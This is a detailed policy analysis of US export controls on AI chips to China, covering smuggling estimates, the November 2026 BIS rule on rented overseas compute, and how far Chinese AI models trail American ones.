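The researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that some sellers claimed implied that the listings covered about 100,000 H100s in total. That is close to the median, but sellers may exaggerate, and several may be offering the same chips.

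Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much computing power was smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The first method started with chips that had allegedly left lawful supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI guessed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. If every allegation were true and every chip had reached China, the total would be 282,000 / 0.25, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate was lower, at 530,000, because it allowed for false allegations and failed smuggling attempts.

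It then estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling, it got a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
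| Epoch AI, from alleged cases | 2024–25 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales in China | 2024–25 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024–25 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Epoch AI took its numbers for sellers and their sales largely from CNAS, and both groups relied on the same few newspaper investigations. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up nearly 90% of the alleged total, and no court has ruled on either.

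Smuggling was probably important to China. In Epoch AI's combined median estimate, smuggled chips provide only about 3% of the world's AI computing power but about a third of China's. For 2025 alone, the median is 480,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 580,000 that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei made that year. Losing 3% of the world's chips would barely affect American buyers, but smuggling gave Chinese companies about 50% more computing power than they had from legal imports and domestic production.

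### What the trade statistics show

SemiAnalysis gave a higher total in December 2026, when Nanos and colleagues wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They based this on the firm's private data and published some of the supporting trade statistics.

China's customs records show server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports to China that Taiwan records. Most of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where the product is shipped. If a Taiwanese server goes through Malaysia to China, China records an import from Taiwan and Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which companies can sell to China without a licence.

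Nanos and colleagues therefore rely more on prices. In 2026 the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and few machines other than AI servers cost that much. They estimate that these suspicious imports were worth about $11 billion or more that year.

This is good evidence that many AI servers reached China, but it doesn't account for all 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. If each held eight Blackwells, that would be 220,000 chips, which would need around 0.4 gigawatts at perhaps 2 kilowatts per chip, including a share of the server and cooling. The rest must come from earlier years, other routes or SemiAnalysis's private data, which outsiders can't check. Nanos and colleagues think the largest source is re-exports from the United States itself.

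Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million GPUs. This is correct only if the power figure counts just the chips and each one draws about a kilowatt. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 B200s, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. That is slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range, though SemiAnalysis's figure probably also includes chips smuggled in 2026.

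Juniewicz's narrower comparison for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in how the two countries record indirect shipments could explain some of this gap too. Customs data are most useful as a check on the other estimates, and they make the lowest ones, such as 10,000 chips in a year, hard to believe.

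### Megaspeed, Super Micro and Huang's testimony

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how hard it can be to find out where chips are. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In late 2025 Nvidia inspected its sites at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them, but it didn't say how many it had found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

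Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, less than a third of the number of Nvidia chips that Megaspeed, a rental company, had bought. If Nvidia did find all of Megaspeed's chips, the alleged cases that Epoch AI started from would total about 171,000 H100-equivalents, not 282,000. But Grunewald also cites The Information, whose sources said that Chinese companies had moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, though some of these may have been Megaspeed's.

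The evidence is stronger for Super Micro, an American server maker. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that US authorities arrested one of the company's co-founders and two colleagues on 19 March 2026, accusing them of deceiving auditors to send Nvidia servers to China. The indictment covers servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, though prosecutors believe most went there.

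A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Thailand, which had only a few hundred megawatts. A supplier could have noticed this mismatch without inspecting anything.

Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and hadn't knowingly sent chips to China. He said the smuggling happened several sales later, among the customers of its customers' customers.

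The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) also reported his testimony that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections and Nvidia had then stopped selling to it. In November, Huang had said that Nvidia "counted every one" of the chips. Both statements can be true only if Nvidia later saw the chips it had been blocked from inspecting. Huang also acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which he had not reported to Nvidia's board or the government. The Justice Department is investigating.

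The government's oversight is also in question. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed, which would show what the department told Nvidia and when (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Computing power rented abroad

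Most of Megaspeed's known activity was legal. A Chinese company can send its data and programs to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. The distance hardly slows training, because the chips exchange data with each other inside the data centre.

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that foreign data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. This fits the smuggling estimates reasonably well. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025, the total there was about 2 million. Foreign data centres, at 30% of the combined total, would add about 860,000. Smuggled and rented chips together would then make up just over half of what Chinese companies used, compared with Grunewald's estimate of almost half.

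Renting was also growing quickly. Before the November restrictions, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies would have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The second figure is about three and a half times the number of H200s that the January rule allows Nvidia to export to China. Congress and BIS had spent a year arguing about H200 licences while a larger supply was becoming available to rent without a licence.

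A ban on rentals would do little to relieve the shortage in the United States, even if every chip went to an American company. An extra 1.8 million H100-equivalents is less than 8% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, and a smaller share of its 2027 output.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published new restrictions on 19 November, effective the same day. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

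The first restriction applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Sellers need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips involved:

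$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s} \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 333 \text{ B200s}$$

With 760 H100s, a company would need about four years to repeat the training of Meta's Llama 3.1. The threshold therefore allows small projects but not frontier training. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between linked buildings.

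The licence requirement also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre later starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that did so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case. It made an exception for systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

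The second restriction depends on the destination. Sellers now need a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be sent on to other countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore still equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but the restriction on serving Chinese customers applies to it too.

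The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or stricter treatment under the export controls.

### Effects on suppliers, lenders and data centres

Suppliers reacted within days. Nanos and colleagues, citing Chosun Biz, report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers they had already ordered. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

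Lenders have also become cautious. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At $400,000 for a server with eight Blackwells, the loan would pay for about 9,600 chips, nearly 30 times the new threshold. Tencent and Alibaba have warned investors that the restrictions could delay their plans.

The shortage makes the BIS rule easier for Nvidia, which has other customers waiting, than for the data centres. Nvidia raised its growth forecast two days after BIS announced the rule, which suggests it expected no lasting loss of sales, though it may not have had time to work out the rule's effects. A Malaysian operator has already paid for its building and power. It can probably sell its chips at a good price while they are scarce, but it may struggle to replace its Chinese tenants, since it now needs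 a licence for new chips even if it serves only Malaysians.

### Gaps in the rule and bills in Congress

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build one there and use it from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so there is no export to license. American officials could at least find and inspect such a site, which they often can't do in Southeast Asia.

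The threshold leaves another gap, because a Chinese company might rent a few hundred chips at each of many data centres. It could run a copy of a finished model at each site, but the chips couldn't exchange data between sites fast enough to help it train a large model. The exception for recommendation systems is also hard to police, since the same chips can run a shop's recommendations one week and train a language model the next.

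Outside the five named countries, much depends on what sellers know about their customers. BIS requires sellers to investigate who owns and controls a customer, but ownership can be hard to establish. C4ADS found a network of owners behind Megaspeed with possible ties to China. According to Grunewald, Alibaba had reportedly lent the company money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral, which makes the distinction between renting chips and owning them less clear.

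Stricter limits on renting could also increase smuggling. Chinese companies that lose their foreign data centres will compete for the chips inside China and may pay smugglers more. Smuggled chips would be a worse outcome for the United States than rented ones, because the United States could not cut off access to them. The rule therefore depends on better enforcement against smuggling. CNAS recommended raising BIS's budget from $191 million to the $313 million the White House had requested for 2026, and rewarding whistleblowers with a share of the fines.

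Lawyers may also challenge the rule. BIS had held since 2009 that remote computing was not an export, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's new claims about the legality of past rentals contestable. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. The Remote Access Security Act, one of the bills that Nanos and colleagues expect Congress to take up, would add control over remote access to the export law itself. A court challenge would then be harder to win, and a later administration could not argue that it lacked the power to restrict rentals.

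Companies could do the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require with software like that proposed by CNAS, which lets an owner prove that a chip isn't in China. One way is to time how long the chip takes to answer a signal from a known server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Such a check could have quickly settled the question of Megaspeed's missing chips, but it can't show who is renting a chip in Malaysia or what they are using it for.

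## Whether fewer chips mean weaker AI

Even if few chips get past an export control, the control weakens a rival's AI only if the rival needed the chips it was denied. That depends on how it would have used them. AI developers use compute for one large training run, for the experiments before it, and for serving users afterward. Companies and armed forces also train small models for narrow jobs, which takes very little compute.

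### What a lab gives up first

China can already manage a single very large training run. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its 2025 model Grok 4, about 13 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. One H100 working at 40% of its peak speed would need about 40,000 years to do that many. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, so it could in theory repeat the run in six months. In practice it would take longer, because Huawei's chips fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do.

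Chinese companies have begun to try such runs on Chinese chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

With fewer chips, a training run takes longer. Horinger has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Colossus 2 could finish Grok 4's training run in under two weeks. If the run failed, Colossus 2's owner could start again the same month, while a lab at Horinger would have lost half a year.

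A lab that is short of chips will usually keep its final training run at full size, because a smaller run gives a weaker model. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and uses 20 for the final run, 40 for experiments and 40 for serving users. If it loses half its chips and still uses 20 units for the run, the compute left for experiments and users falls from 80 units to 30, a cut of more than 60%, although the lab still releases a large model.

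Running fewer experiments slows the development of the next model. Researchers test each new design or training method on smaller models first. With fewer tests, they find fewer improvements and take bigger risks in the final training run.

Having fewer chips to run models for customers means fewer users, slower answers or stricter limits on use. It also means less income. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, though low Chinese prices probably explain part of the gap. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND argued that a compute advantage "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time" (quoted in Hanso, 2025).

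### Small models and military uses

Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. Suppose a military laboratory downloads a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may copy, and trains it further on a billion tokens of the laboratory's own documents. That takes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or 17 hours on a single server with eight H100s.

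Olmo 3.1 Think, a model of this size with 32 billion parameters, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (Stanford HAI, 2026). Small models also gain the most from further training. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared open-weight models with versions that other developers had adapted. The best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, and their advantage was largest among small models.

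Many military tasks, such as spotting vehicles in drone footage or predicting when an engine will fail, need even smaller models, so a cap of several hundred thousand chips does not prevent them. Even the 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutes would fill seven servers.

Cyberattacks are different, because the most capable models are much better at them. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached, on average, step 17 of the 32 needed to break fully into a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome,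 Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best American models. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. An attacker with enough chips can therefore make up for some of a model's weakness by trying repeatedly. The simulated network had no defenders, however, and those at a real company might notice the failed attempts. The tests also can't show whether Kimi K3 did worse because Moonshot lacked chips or because it had trained the model less on such tasks.

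### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate where the AI chips made since 2022 have gone. It put 72% of their computing power in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. On those numbers, the United States would have about 12.3 million and China 1.7 million.

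Estimates that count known data centres are less reliable for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

Chinese companies also use chips in other countries. If rented foreign data centres supply 30% of their compute, as Hutong Research estimates, and the chips in China supply the rest, then Chinese companies use about 14% of the world's total.

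However, a country's share of AI compute is a poor guide to how much any one lab has. Less than half of the world's AI compute probably goes to the leading American labs, and a government or a large company can concentrate a small national supply on a few projects. But Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so their advantage over a lab such as Moonshot may be growing even if the national shares stay the same.

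World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If China's stock grew at that rate too, the time it would need to reach today's American level is:

$$\frac{\ln(72/10)}{\ln 3.3} \approx 1.65 \text{ years}$$

That is about 20 months, or 16 if China's share is 14%. Chinese models would be that far behind if capability depended only on national compute, but the actual gap is smaller.

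### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and accounts for how hard each one is. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and finds when the best American model last scored no higher, treating a difference of up to one point as a tie. The time since then is the lag, which averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025.

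The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a similar method borrowed from school exams. CAISI (2026) assumes that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

The evaluation estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. In these tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in spring 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 looked only about two months behind.

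*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated Kimi K3's lag in several ways, and the choice of benchmark again affected the result.

| Measure | Model or period | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI's tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek's published tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 2 months |
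| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | about 1.5 months |
| ECI, preliminary score | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, comparing trend lines | Kimi K3, July 2026 | about 6 months |

The Artificial Analysis index gives a lot of weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths. Kimi K3 did much worse in advanced mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old American model.

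Other measures compare the models' performance instead of estimating a lag in months. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, according to The Next Web (2026). A lead of that size means users would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on top benchmarks at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.

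In mid-2026, China was more likely four to eight months behind the US in frontier AI than level with it. Some analysts concluded that the US lead had gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The ECI and CAISI results make that conclusion hard to accept.

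That range covers only models the public can use. Anthropic gave selected users a stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. scaling01 extended each lab's trend and expected Moonshot to match that model around the end of December, about eight and a half months later.

### What Chinese companies expect

After the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, Chinese companies began to say openly that they needed more American chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the company might need longer to develop a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for new data centres, Kok and colleagues reported.

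Moonshot expects a larger effect. Its major releases usually come six months apart, but that gap could grow to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A longer gap between releases increases the lag even if each new model is no further behind at release. Suppose each Moonshot model is five months behind when it comes out. With a release every six months, the lag grows to 11 months just before the next release and averages eight. With a release every 12 months, it grows to 17 months and averages 11. China's overall lag would rise less, because other Chinese labs would release models in between. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

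These are forecasts, and Moonshot's comes from unnamed people. Still, a listed company such as Tencent has little to gain from telling investors that its next model may be late. The warnings also fit what each company owns. Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were best placed because they had invested early in data centres at home. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals.

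### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

Critics of the controls argue that a shortage leads Chinese engineers to learn to use chips more efficiently. Their best-known example is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a less capable chip that Nvidia made for China. Epoch AI estimates that some Chinese models have needed little compute.

| Model | Released | Training operations | ECI score |
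|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

R1 beat GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Kimi K2 Thinking came within about two points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. GPT-5 also beat Grok 4 with far less compute, so American labs differ widely in efficiency too. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but an error of several times would not close the gap between Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4.

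Newer work suggests the same. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into compressing models and into running and adapting them with little computation. Chinese programmers also increased their copying of open language-model projects around major American policy changes, much more than American programmers did. Both findings are correlations, and Chinese companies would have wanted cheaper models anyway.

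In November 2026 the Chinese lab Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Kimi K3 is weaker support for the objection than it first seems. It arrived months before Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and others had expected a Chinese model that good, and Fortune (2026) called this a remarkable closing of the gap despite the controls. But Moonshot achieved this partly by building a model almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, and scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 still reasons less efficiently than American models. Using more compute for each answer also means that a lab's chips can serve fewer users.

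The usual reply to the objection is that efficiency also helps those with more chips. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can apply them to far more compute. If a new method makes every chip ten times as useful on both sides, a lead of 7 to 1 stays at 7 to 1. Only an improvement that the other side can't copy changes the ratio. American labs are also short of chips in 2026, so they have their own reasons to use them efficiently.

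The reply is weaker if the aim is to keep China below a fixed level of capability. Suppose the compute needed to build a dangerous system falls by two-thirds every year. A lab with a ninth of the required compute could then build the system in two years without any new chips. Withholding chips would delay the system by those two years, giving others time to prepare, but would not prevent it.

### Learning from American models

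Distillation is another way to save compute. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs fewer experiments and doesn't have to produce all its training examples itself, so in effect it gets some of the benefit of the chips used for the stronger model.

Anthropic has reported several times that it traced distillation to Chinese labs, but nobody outside the companies knows how much it helped them. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025. This could be because of distillation, because following a known path is easier than finding one, or because scaling01 chose China's fastest-improving labs for the comparison.

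The delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is better evidence. Z.AI had planned to release the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One person familiar with the work told The Business Times that American companies' better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, and that the new chip restrictions could push the release into 2027. If these safeguards keep improving, Chinese labs will have to do more of the work on their own chips, and a chip shortage will hurt them more.

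### China's advantage in electricity

Power is cheap and plentiful in China, so it can use chips that would be too inefficient elsewhere. Horinger needs about 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. That is more than twice what B200s need for the same computing power.

Electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips, though. China's electricity supply would matter more if Huawei could build far more accelerators, or if American companies had chips they couldn't yet power. Neither was generally true in 2026, but both could be by the 2030s, and the American lead in compute would then shrink even if the controls held.

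### Separating the controls from the shortage

Chinese labs would have been short of chips in 2026 even without export controls. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production limited how fast anyone could add compute. Richer American buyers would also have outbid Chinese labs for many of the chips. A delay in releasing a Chinese model therefore doesn't prove that the controls work.

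Chinese labs have got much of their compute from smuggled and rented chips, so a good Chinese model doesn't prove that export controls fail. A lab's success with restricted Nvidia chips shows that the controls leaked, but not that chips don't matter.

Access to chips isn't enough by itself either. The French company Mistral can freely buy Nvidia's best accelerators, yet its main model of May 2025 scored slightly lower on the ECI than a DeepSeek model from that March. The difference is within the margin of error, but Mistral's access to chips had not put it ahead.

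The delay between buying chips and releasing a model makes the evidence even harder to interpret. A company has to receive its chips, install them, run experiments and train a model before anyone can measure the result, and it keeps using its old chips throughout. BIS ended H800 sales in October 2023, but DeepSeek released V3, trained on H800s, 14 months later. Many people used V3 to judge the controls then in force, although DeepSeek had trained it on chips that an earlier version of the rules allowed.

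The restriction on rented compute is a better test. It took effect suddenly and applied to Chinese companies, while the worldwide shortage continued for everyone. Moonshot depends on rented chips much more than Alibaba or Tencent does. If Moonshot's releases slow down in 2027 and its larger rivals' do not, the restriction is a likely cause. Better safeguards against distillation could also slow Moonshot, so the comparison would have to account for how much each company had relied on American models' answers.
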